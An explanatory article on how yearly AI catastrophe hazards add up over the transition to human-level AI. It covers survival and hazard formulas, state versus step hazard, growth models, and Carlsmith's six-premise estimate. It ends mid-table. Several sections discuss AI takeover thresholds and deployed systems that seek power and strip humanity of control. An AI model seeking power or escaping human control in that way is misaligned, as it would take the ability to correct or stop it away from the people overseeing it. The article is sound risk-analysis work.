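# Cumulative AI risk across the transition to human-level AI: how yearly hazards add up to large total probabilities

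## How a small yearly chance becomes a large total

Cumulative AI risk is the chance that an AI catastrophe happens at some point over several years, rather than in a particular year. Researchers apply the idea mainly to the transition to human-level AI, the years in which AI systems go from doing some intellectual work as well as people to doing nearly all of it as well as the best people. "Catastrophe" usually means a permanent loss of human control over such systems, but definitions vary, which affects the estimates.

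A risk that looks tolerable in any one year may not be tolerable over the whole transition to human-level AI. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding it is 98 per cent in a single year but only about 82 per cent over ten years, so the chance that it happens at some point in the decade is nearly one in five. Hardly anyone disputes this arithmetic, but people disagree about how large the yearly chances are, how they change as AI systems improve and how long the exposure lasts. As a result, published totals range from about one per cent to well above half.

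### The two formulas

The easiest way to reach a total is through survival. To get through ten years, the world has to get through each of them in turn. With a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, the chance of ten safe years is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 81.7 per cent, and the total probability of catastrophe is the remaining 18.3 per cent. For yearly chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the general rule is

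P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the chance is the same in every period this shrinks to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is how the philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, writes the relation between what he terms period risk and cumulative risk. Over ten years it gives:

| Chance each year | Plain sum over ten years | Total probability over ten years |
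|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 20% | 18.3% |
| 5% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 65.1% |

Adding the yearly chances works well enough when they are small. It fails at the bottom of the table, where the sum reaches 100% even though the world has a better than one-in-three chance of surviving. The sum is too high because it counts the risk from later years even in cases where the world has not survived an earlier one.

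For the same reason, cutting the yearly chance by some proportion does not cut the total by the same proportion. Reducing the yearly chance from 2 per cent to 1 per cent nearly halves the ten-year total, but reducing it from 10 per cent to 5 per cent cuts the ten-year total by only 38 per cent. A claim that a safety measure "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether "risk" means the yearly chance or the total.

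A year is an arbitrary unit, and the danger may change a good deal within one. Models of the subject mostly use a hazard rate instead. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines it as the chance, per month, of catastrophe striking at a given moment in a world that has escaped it up to then. Summing the rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. On a graph of the rate against time, H is the area under the curve. The total probability is then

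P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential comes from the same multiplication of survival chances. If we divide a year with a constant hazard rate of h into n equal slices, each slice carries a chance of about h/n. The chance of getting through all of them is then (1 − h/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−h) as the slices get thinner. Multiplying the survival chances of successive years means adding their exponents. Unlike probabilities, hazards therefore add exactly, which is the main reason for using them. In Gan's example, a rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a total probability of about 11 per cent.

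The hazard rate and H are not probabilities, so both can exceed 1. An H of 1 corresponds to a total probability of 63 per cent, an H of 2 to 86 per cent and an H of 3 to 95 per cent. In Gan's main scenario the rate peaks at 1.20 a month, which would give a probability of about 70 per cent, not 120, if it held for one month. The two formulas agree as long as one converts between their inputs. A yearly chance of p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p) for that year. The difference is negligible at 1 per cent, which becomes 0.01005, but starts to matter at 16 per cent, which becomes 0.174.

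### When the yearly chance rises

Constant chances are a poor picture of a technology that gets more powerful every year. Suppose instead that the chance of catastrophe starts at half a per cent and doubles annually for six years. (The numbers are an illustration and come from no forecast.)

| Year | Chance in that year, given survival so far | Chance of reaching the year safely | Contribution to the total, in percentage points |
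|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1% | 99.5% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2% | 98.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 96.5% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 8% | 92.7% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 16% | 85.3% | 13.6 |

The total probability is 28.4 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent if the yearly chances are simply added. Nearly half of the total comes from the last year, and about three quarters from the last two. A constant chance of 5.4 per cent a year would give the same total, but that is more than ten times the chance in the first year.

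Consider someone at the end of year three. Three years have passed without disaster, and the accumulated chance of disaster over them was only about 3.5 per cent. The chance of catastrophe in the three years still to come is 25.8 per cent, so the safe years have bought very little relief. (They might count as evidence that the assumed chances were too high, but that is a question about how well anyone knows the rate, and the arithmetic here takes the rate as given.)

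Each figure in the second column has to be conditional on survival so far, because the catastrophe can happen only once. The hazard for year six, for example, applies only to worlds that reach the start of that year without a catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a 2026 paper that also models hazard over the takeoff to human-level AI, treats the catastrophe as an absorbing state, which the world never leaves once it enters, and so states its hazard "conditional on no catastrophe so far".

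Forecasters do not always make clear whether a yearly figure assumes that no catastrophe has happened earlier. "16 per cent in year six" might instead mean a 16 per cent chance, viewed from today, that the catastrophe happens in that year. Figures of this second sort can be added directly, and if all six were of this sort, the total would be exactly 31.5 per cent. The conditional chance for year six would then be about 19 per cent, which is 16 per cent divided by the 84.5 per cent chance of reaching that year without a catastrophe. The gap between the two figures is modest in this example but grows quickly when the chances are larger.

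### Today's rate, a later year's rate and a century's total

In the six-year example, the risk from AI is 0.5 per cent a year now, 16 per cent in a particular future year and 28.4 per cent over all six years. All three are correct answers to some version of "how risky is AI?", so quoting the first does not rebut someone who quoted the third.

A 20 per cent total over a hundred years works out at an average hazard of 0.22 per cent a year, but that average is not an estimate of the danger today. If nearly all of the hazard falls in a single decade, the yearly rate is about 2.2 per cent in that decade and close to zero in the other nine. We cannot tell from the century total which decade that is, or whether it has begun.

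The unit of exposure, such as a company-month, needs as much care as the date. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule requiring each company to stay below a 1 per cent existential risk per month. Three companies running at that limit for a year would accumulate 36 company-months of exposure and a total risk of 30.4 per cent. The group compares its figure with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per aircraft flight-hour. Expressed per hour, 1 per cent a month is roughly 14,000 times that limit.

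The total also depends on how long a period it covers. A constant hazard rate, however low, makes catastrophe certain if the exposure never ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, express this using the area under the hazard curve. Long-run survival is possible only if that area is finite, which roughly requires the world to keep getting safer. A constant rate of 0.02 a year leaves a 13.5 per cent chance of surviving one century and almost none of surviving five. If the rate starts at 0.02 but halves every ten years, the area H is only 0.29 over all future time, and the total probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent. Almost all of the difference between the two cases arises after the first decade or two.

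Thorstad thinks total risk is a misleading basis for some decisions. He criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined humanity living on Earth for another billion years and put an enormous value on cutting the total risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point. Even that small a cut requires humanity to have at least a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving the whole period. Because a billion years is ten million centuries, the risk per century would have to fall to one or two in a million. Thorstad adds that people alive today have little influence over danger a thousand centuries away, so a total of this kind combines risks they can change with risks they cannot.

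Both points are right for a billion years, but they apply much less to a transition of a few years or decades. Many of the same companies and governments will exist for most of that time, and what they do in the early years can change the hazard in later ones.

### What the total is a total of

Here "catastrophe" means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as in Gan, except where a source defines it differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, from any technology. Thorstad models only extinction. Other estimates cover events that kill more than some number of people, such as a billion.

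These events overlap but are not the same. People could permanently lose control of AI systems and still survive. A group could also use an AI system it fully controls to make a weapon that kills a billion people, which would pass the death threshold. So the total probability of one event does not set an upper or lower bound on the total for another without further assumptions about how the two are related.

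*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out what the links look like. Let C stand for a specified AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and E for a permanent existential outcome. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The first term is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to the permanent outcome. The second covers routes without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. In an invented example, C has a 20 per cent chance, a quarter of such catastrophes lead to the permanent outcome, and the gradual route adds 2 percentage points, so P(E) is 7 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about everything could therefore report different figures, one giving P(C) as 20 per cent and the other P(E) as 7 per cent. The equation holds only if both events refer to the same period and the same deployment of AI, and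 comparisons of published estimates often fail to meet this condition.

Loss of control is also hard to date. A takeover by AI systems would probably involve many steps, each giving the systems a little more power, and the AI Futures Project describes several possible thresholds. An early one is the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or the US government can no longer shut down the frontier AI companies. A late one is the death of more than a billion people. The group leans towards the early thresholds because governments may have lost the power to intervene well before a late one is crossed, but it concedes that the early ones are vaguer and may be harder to agree on. The choice of threshold affects how the hazard is divided between years, and an early threshold may date the catastrophe to a time when daily life still looks normal.

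### Human-level AI as a span

The predicted date for human-level AI depends heavily on how the term is worded. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of every human occupation, even though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. For this reason, the group mostly drops the term "artificial general intelligence" and uses a sequence of narrower milestones.

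The period between two of them matters most for the totals. The first of the two is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. An AI passes the test if, taken back to the present and given 5 per cent of the project's computing power, it would let the project go as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. Another test is whether a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. *How to pace the US frontier* gives median dates for this milestone from members of the group, ranging from 2027 to 2030, each with wide uncertainty.

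The second milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system meets this milestone if, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 per cent of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Between the first and second milestones comes a system that matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, at which point AI research can continue without human researchers. Superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best humans, comes after the second milestone.

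The takeoff period is the time from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, it lasts 1.5 years if nobody slows it down, and Gan uses that figure in his model. It could be much longer or shorter. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put the chance of going from the Automated Coder all the way to superintelligence at 30 per cent within one year and 60 per cent within three.

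A total for the takeoff period excludes any danger before the Automated Coder or after the second milestone. Gan's main calculation assumes that the danger ends at the second milestone, for example because a top-expert-dominating AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. Within the period, the total depends on how the hazard arises. Some risk may build up for as long as a dangerous system is operating, and some may come with each advance to a stronger system. A three-year takeoff and an eighteen-month takeoff can therefore carry different total risks even if they involve the same advances in capability.

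## Danger from time spent and danger from each advance

Whether a slower takeoff is safer depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a dangerous state, which builds up for as long as the state lasts, from the risk of taking a particular step. Gan applies this distinction to AI. State hazard builds up while a system is in use, because every extra month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system adds step hazard, because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. Gan treats step hazard as depending on how far capability advances, regardless of how fast. He compares the two to the dangers of a climbing expedition, which runs some risk on each day it spends high on the mountain and some on each stretch it climbs.

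If development slows down, the same advances take longer, so state hazard grows and step hazard stays the same. During a complete halt there is no step hazard, but the systems already in use remain dangerous.

### One path at three speeds

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the world spends four years with AI systems that carry a hazard of 0.02 a year. It then makes one advance, with a step hazard of 0.05, and spends two years with stronger systems that carry a hazard of 0.06 a year. After that the danger ends. The middle column below gives the total at this speed, and the columns on either side give the totals for the same path at half and double speed.

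| | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems, 0.02 a year | 8 years: 0.16 | 4 years: 0.08 | 2 years: 0.04 |
| The advance | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stronger systems, 0.06 a year | 4 years: 0.24 | 2 years: 0.12 | 1 year: 0.06 |
| Cumulative hazard H | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total probability P | 36% | 22% | 14% |

Doubling the speed of development lowers the total hazard but raises the average hazard per year from 0.042 to 0.05. People living through the faster version therefore face more danger each year, but for three years instead of six. Even instant development would not bring the total to zero, because the advance alone carries a probability of 4.9 per cent.

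Speed matters this much because state hazard makes up four fifths of the hazard at normal speed. If the same H of 0.25 were half state and half step hazard, the total would be 31 per cent at half speed and 17 per cent at double speed. The true split for AI is unknown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses a state share of one half in its takeoff scenario and lists it as an assumption.

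### From dates to technology levels

Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out the general case. They describe the world by a single technology level, A, which rises continuously and without limit. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on A, so they write it δ(A). Technological advances can raise or lower this rate. For example, a widespread ability to engineer pathogens would raise it, and better vaccines or earlier detection of new diseases would lower it.

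Since technology passes through each level exactly once, one can add up the cumulative hazard H level by level instead of year by year:

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, the amount by which technology rises per year, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends on each unit of technology. The table above is a two-level version of this calculation, with the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the years spent there. Because speed appears only in the denominator, moving faster through any range of technology lowers the hazard from that range without changing the rest of the integral. A sudden leap forward removes the hazard from the levels it skips.

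In this model, acceleration lowers the total risk even if the next few technologies are more dangerous than the present ones, because the world would have had to pass through them anyway and now spends less time doing so. People at the time could easily conclude that acceleration had made the world less safe, because the higher hazard rate would arrive sooner.

The argument requires H to be finite. If it is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary acceleration can't change that, though a permanent one might. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 a year divided by the technology level, which is 1 today. If technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the hazard rate shrinks exponentially, H comes to 0.5 over all future time, and the world has a 61 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology instead rises by a fixed 0.02 each year, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but too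 slowly for H to be finite. The chance of survival falls to 22 per cent after a thousand years and continues towards zero.

In the extreme case of permanent stagnation, the hazard rate stays where it was when progress stopped, and any positive constant rate eventually ends in catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate then may have been well below today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century, and enough repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

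A frozen world could still last a long time. At a hazard of 0.0001 a year, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving another thousand years. A commenter in an online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, pointed out that a society at a low level of risk might do better to stay there than to cross a very high peak in risk on the way to safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept something close to this. They find that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy where long-run survival is impossible anyway. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could therefore prefer the freeze, though someone who cares about the indefinite future could not, at least in the simple model. The freeze also has to be permanent, because a world that stops for fifty years and then resumes must still cross the same peak, after fifty extra years of state hazard.

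### Safety work that depends on the calendar

The result holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A multiplied by x, where x stands for policies and tools that promote safety. These improve with calendar time, with x = 1/(1 + t)², and speeding up technology does not make them improve faster.

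Suppose technology rises as the square root of 1 + t. The hazard rate is then (1 + t) to the power −1.5, and its total over all time is 2, which leaves a 13.5 per cent chance of survival. If technology accelerates and rises as (1 + t) to the power 1.5 instead, the hazard rate becomes (1 + t) to the power −0.5. Its total is then infinite, so catastrophe is certain, because technology now outpaces the safety measures. Acceleration has the same effect whenever the slower exponent is below 1 and the faster one is above 1.

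The six-year example also leaves out this effect, because it holds fixed the hazard rate of each kind of system, the size of the step and the point at which the danger ends. At half speed, safety researchers have eight years before the advance instead of four. If they used the time to lower the hazard of the advance and of the stronger systems, half speed could be safer. The first stage contributes 0.16 at half speed, so to match the normal-speed total of 0.25, they would have to use the four extra years to cut the later hazard from 0.29 to 0.09, a reduction of 69 per cent.

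Nobody knows whether four years of safety research would achieve that. Some of the work clearly takes calendar time, such as passing legislation, negotiating treaties and training new researchers. Other work depends on having better AI systems to study and use. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that safety researchers get far more done with current models than they could with those of a few years earlier. To the extent that this is right, faster AI progress lets some of the safety work happen sooner.

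But a race to build stronger AI speeds up one technology relative to almost everything else, whereas in the simple model all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that people can often advance or delay particular technologies separately, and that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well lower the danger from pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. They also say explicitly that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

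### Danger that comes with each step

The opposite extreme is a world with no state hazard. Charles I. Jones models such a world in *Life and Growth* (2016), where he discusses dangers such as self-replicating machines and accidents in high-energy physics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it as a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology has some chance of ending everything and a society that stops inventing is perfectly safe.

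In a model where all the risk comes from the advances themselves, their timing does not affect the total. Twenty advances with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each give a total probability of 18.2 per cent, whether they take five years or fifty. The only ways to lower the total are to make each advance safer or to make fewer of them.

When technology grows at a steady percentage rate, the Russian roulette model gives a constant hazard rate, so catastrophe is certain if growth never ends. Slower growth only postpones it. The best policy can then be to develop technology up to some level and stop, provided that people value extra consumption much less as they get richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones finds that whether a society should continue rapid AI progress or stop depends heavily on this assumption. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same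 amount of wellbeing, existential risk carries remarkably little weight in his models.

One exponent connects the two extremes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate be proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Passing through a given range of technology twice as fast then multiplies the hazard from that range by 2 to the power ζ − 1:

| ζ | Hazard from the same advances at double speed | Case |
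|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halves | Pure state hazard |
| 1 | Stays the same | Russian roulette |
| 2 | Doubles | Rushed steps are more dangerous |

The last row corresponds to a plausible worry about AI, that the same sequence of advances becomes more dangerous when it happens quickly. A company that trains its next system before anyone has understood the current one loses the chance to learn from its mistakes. An exponent between 0 and 1 would mean that each step is safer when steps come faster, perhaps because one precaution can cover several experiments at once. For instance, one system that monitors wastewater for new diseases protects against many laboratory accidents, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

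### What changed in the 2026 version

The analysis above comes from the December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, in which they mainly ask whether an acceleration raises or lowers the cumulative hazard. They have since rewritten the paper. The new version appeared on 23 December 2025 and is dated 5 January 2026 in later citations. In its abstract, they ask instead which rate of technological growth minimizes the cumulative hazard. They object to a growing literature that treats stagnation as perfectly safe, since this is true only if no existing technology is dangerous. They conclude that the safest growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk.

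The new question allows for the possibility that growth is too fast. In a passage from the revised paper that the business newsletter 2PM reproduces in *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a hazard that rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1). The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

In the six-year example, suppose ζ is 2 for the advance, so that its hazard doubles when development goes twice as fast. At double speed, state hazard falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and step hazard rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the total probability is 18 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at normal speed. At four times normal speed the total returns to 22 per cent, and at eight times it is 35 per cent. Double speed is the safest here, but if the step hazard at normal speed were larger, the safest speed could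 be below normal.

2PM concludes from the paper that speed is the only way to reduce exposure and that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". This goes well beyond the passage it reproduces. Knowing that the safest speed is above zero does not tell us whether AI development is now slower or faster than that speed. That depends on the size of the state hazard and on ζ, and nobody has measured either. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh reads the paper more cautiously in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He takes it to show that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on whether protection keeps up.

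### The time of perils

In all of these models, long-run survival depends on the hazard eventually falling. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that it will. Its best-known supporters, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord, hold that humanity has recently acquired the power to destroy itself, and that the danger is unusually high for now but will become much lower if humanity gets through this period. Natural dangers are too small to rule out a long future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year.

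The value of reducing risk today depends heavily on whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent in every century, forever. Eliminating this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the next ten centuries from 10.7 to 13.4 per cent, but the chance of surviving indefinitely stays at zero. If the 20 per cent risk applies to this century alone, eliminating it raises the chance of surviving indefinitely from 80 to 100 per cent.

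Totals for the AI transition usually rely on a more limited version of the same idea. Gan's total, for example, only counts risk up to top-expert-dominating AI. If the danger continues past that point, such a total is a poor guide to the chance of avoiding a loss of control in the decades that follow.

Thorstad objects that writers have mostly asserted that risk will later fall, without giving a strong argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree, and in their slides they call this "a claim defended surprisingly little, for its importance". On most accounts, technology has raised the danger so far, so anyone who expects that trend to reverse needs a reason.

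His other complaint is that writers confuse the risk per century with the cumulative risk over all centuries, as Bostrom does in his billion-year calculation. The two complaints are connected because a moderate-sounding total over a very long period implies a steep fall in the risk per century. Leigh's lecture cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction over the coming century. Anyone who accepts that figure and also thinks humanity has an even chance of lasting a million years has to explain why the average risk after this century would be only about one in 20,000 per century, more than 3,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

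### Do richer societies buy enough safety?

Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer societies buy more safety. In *Securing posterity*, an essay for the magazine Works in Progress, he points out that people today will give up much more to prevent deaths than people a century ago would have, because they are richer and value life more highly relative to other goods. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so its risk grows with its economy. As people get richer, they shift more resources to safety, and eventually the risk begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that getting rich faster may therefore raise the risk in each year but leave fewer dangerous years before it begins to fall.

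Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the idea a mathematical form. At each date society can consume up to its technology level A. It actually consumes a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety, so the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β greater than α

where δ̄ is a constant. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But if society keeps its consumption fixed and puts every further gain into safety, the hazard falls. With α equal to 1 and β equal to 2, which are the values in their simulation, a doubling of technology then halves the hazard rate.

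In practice society will want to consume some of the gains. How it divides them between consumption and safety depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At first the best choice is to consume everything, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, as extra consumption becomes worth less and the future worth more, it makes sense to give up a growing share of output for safety. If γ is above 1, the hazard falls fast enough for H to be finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, society still buys safety but not enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. The paper uses 1.5 as a central estimate of γ, based on economic research.

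With that value, a growth rate of 2 per cent a year and a hazard today of about 0.1 per cent a year, the hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before it starts to fall. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent. In this simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

Thorstad considers the argument from wealth the best available for the time of perils, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of one of his papers. But he objected to an earlier version of the model, in which consumption drives the risk, because the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. Without the link to consumption, he argued, the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model answers this, because technology raises the hazard directly and the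 Kuznets curve still appears. This does meet the objection as stated, but the curve still depends on a planner who correctly weighs consumption against safety for the whole world.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that existing policy towards existential risk is far from optimal, even for people who discount the future at ordinary rates. Leigh explains that one would expect this because when one country pays for protection against a global catastrophe, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others. Companies face the same problem, since they keep much of the profit from a more capable AI system but only a small part of the benefit from a safer one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slower progress would lower the total risk only if the failure of policy were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the gains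 from wealth.

Rising wealth also lowers the hazard slowly. Under the simulation's parameters, the long-run hazard falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. In the eighteen months of a full-speed takeoff, an economy growing at 2 per cent a year gets only 3 per cent richer, which is far too little to change how much safety people are willing to buy. Any fall in the hazard during the takeoff would therefore have to come mainly from safety research and regulation. AI might make growth much faster, but Jones thinks that AI also seems most likely to pose an existential risk in the world where it greatly raises living standards. In that world, the money for safety could arrive quickly, but governments and companies would have only months to spend it well.

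## When yearly chances cannot simply be multiplied

The totals so far come from multiplying the chances of getting through each year without a catastrophe. Many published estimates of AI risk instead come from dividing one route to catastrophe into stages, all of which have to happen, and multiplying the chances of those stages. Each extra stage lowers the estimated risk, whereas each extra year raises it, because a catastrophe in any one year is enough.

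The same arithmetic can therefore support opposite conclusions. If a catastrophe needs ten stages and each has an 80 per cent chance, its total probability is 10.7 per cent. If survival instead needs ten things to go right, each with an 80 per cent chance, the probability of survival is 10.7 per cent and that of catastrophe is 89.3 per cent.

### A chain of six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a detailed chain of this kind for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimates the probability that, by 2070, people permanently lose power to AI systems they built and no longer control. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. Each probability below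 assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
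| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last line gives the probability of an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. The 5.4 per cent in the line above is closer to the probability of a plain loss of control.

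In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes to several premises can produce an increase that large. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five brings the total to 12 per cent. The total also varied widely in Carlsmith's own tests, from about 1 per cent with low-end figures for the premises to about 40 per cent with high-end ones. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

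The premises are stages rather than periods of time, so the total already covers the whole half-century to 2070. Spread evenly, it would be a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year. But an even spread is implausible, because the danger cannot begin until someone builds the systems, and Carlsmith gives a 35 per cent chance that building them will not be feasible by 2070. If it is feasible by then, his figures imply a total risk of 7.9 per cent. That figure is the better measure of the risk from the transition itself, as opposed to the risk by a particular date.

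### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who break an event into many stages tend to estimate too low a total probability, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes and replies to his argument in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages from the starting point, when he should have imagined a world in which Trump had already passed the earlier ones and asked what else would be different.

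Suppose a forecaster gives each of six stages a 50 per cent chance when considering it on its own. The product is 1.6 per cent. But if the first stage happens, that may be a sign that the forecaster had misunderstood the situation. If each later stage has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the product is 16.4 per cent, about ten times as high. Even people who know this find it hard to revise their estimates enough when they are only imagining that the earlier stages have happened.

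Yudkowsky also complains that forecasters forget routes that skip some stages. People tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so a motivated sceptic can push any total towards zero by listing more stages.

Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of only one realistic route to revival. He admits that updating on imagined events is hard, but he thinks the method forces people to think through the steps. Businesses commonly use it to predict how many potential customers will end up buying something, and he thinks it works much better for them than guessing the final figure. The comparison is generous to Carlsmith's argument, though, because businesses can check each step against past customers,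 while his later premises have no past cases to check against.

Carlsmith knew of the criticism and tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also comes to about 5 per cent. He concedes that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He adds that a forecaster who goes straight to the conclusion can overlook stages that all have to happen. He agrees with Yudkowsky that the premises leave out other routes, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident. His total is therefore a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI systems that remain under their control.

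In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that survival, rather than ruin, depends on many conditions all being met. He therefore thinks ruin from misaligned AI is more than 90 per cent likely within our lifetimes. A careful developer must have a big enough lead, or cautious enough rivals, to take its time. Researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The developer's managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under intense time pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

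Soares anticipates the objection that he is committing the same fallacy in reverse, making survival look unlikely by listing many requirements, just as a sceptic can make the risk look small by listing many stages. He agrees that the requirements are correlated and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than their product. Nearly all of them depend on how competently humanity handles AI, so however many he lists, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He thinks this chance is small, citing how badly the US government handled Covid-19. His figure of more than 90 per cent thus depends mainly on this one pessimistic judgement and little on the number of requirements he lists.

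In the replies to Soares's post, the commenter titotal objected that Soares assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith gives a similar step, his fifth premise, only a 40 per cent chance. Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger answered that human intelligence is far below what is possible. He noted that an AI system overtook 2,500 years of human study of Go after about 72 hours of self-play. But Go has fixed rules and a perfect simulator, so the example is better evidence about how fast a machine can surpass people at a game than about whether it could take power from them.

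### When nobody knows the rate

Correlation also distorts totals over several years. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent a year. Otherwise, there is no danger. The chance of catastrophe in the first year is then 2 per cent. Because the difficulty of controlling AI stays the same from year to year in this example, the total can never exceed 20 per cent, however long the exposure lasts, and over 20 years it is 17.6 per cent. Multiplying as if each year carried an independent 2 per cent risk would give a 20-year total of 33.2 per cent.

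The problem also arises when every possible yearly rate is above zero. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is either 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, with both equally likely. The correct method is to work out the total probability for each rate and then average the totals, rather than put the average rate of 5.05 per cent into the survival formula.

| Years | Total if the rate is 0.1% | Total if the rate is 10% | Correct total | Total from the average rate |
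|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 41.0% | 20.7% | 22.8% |
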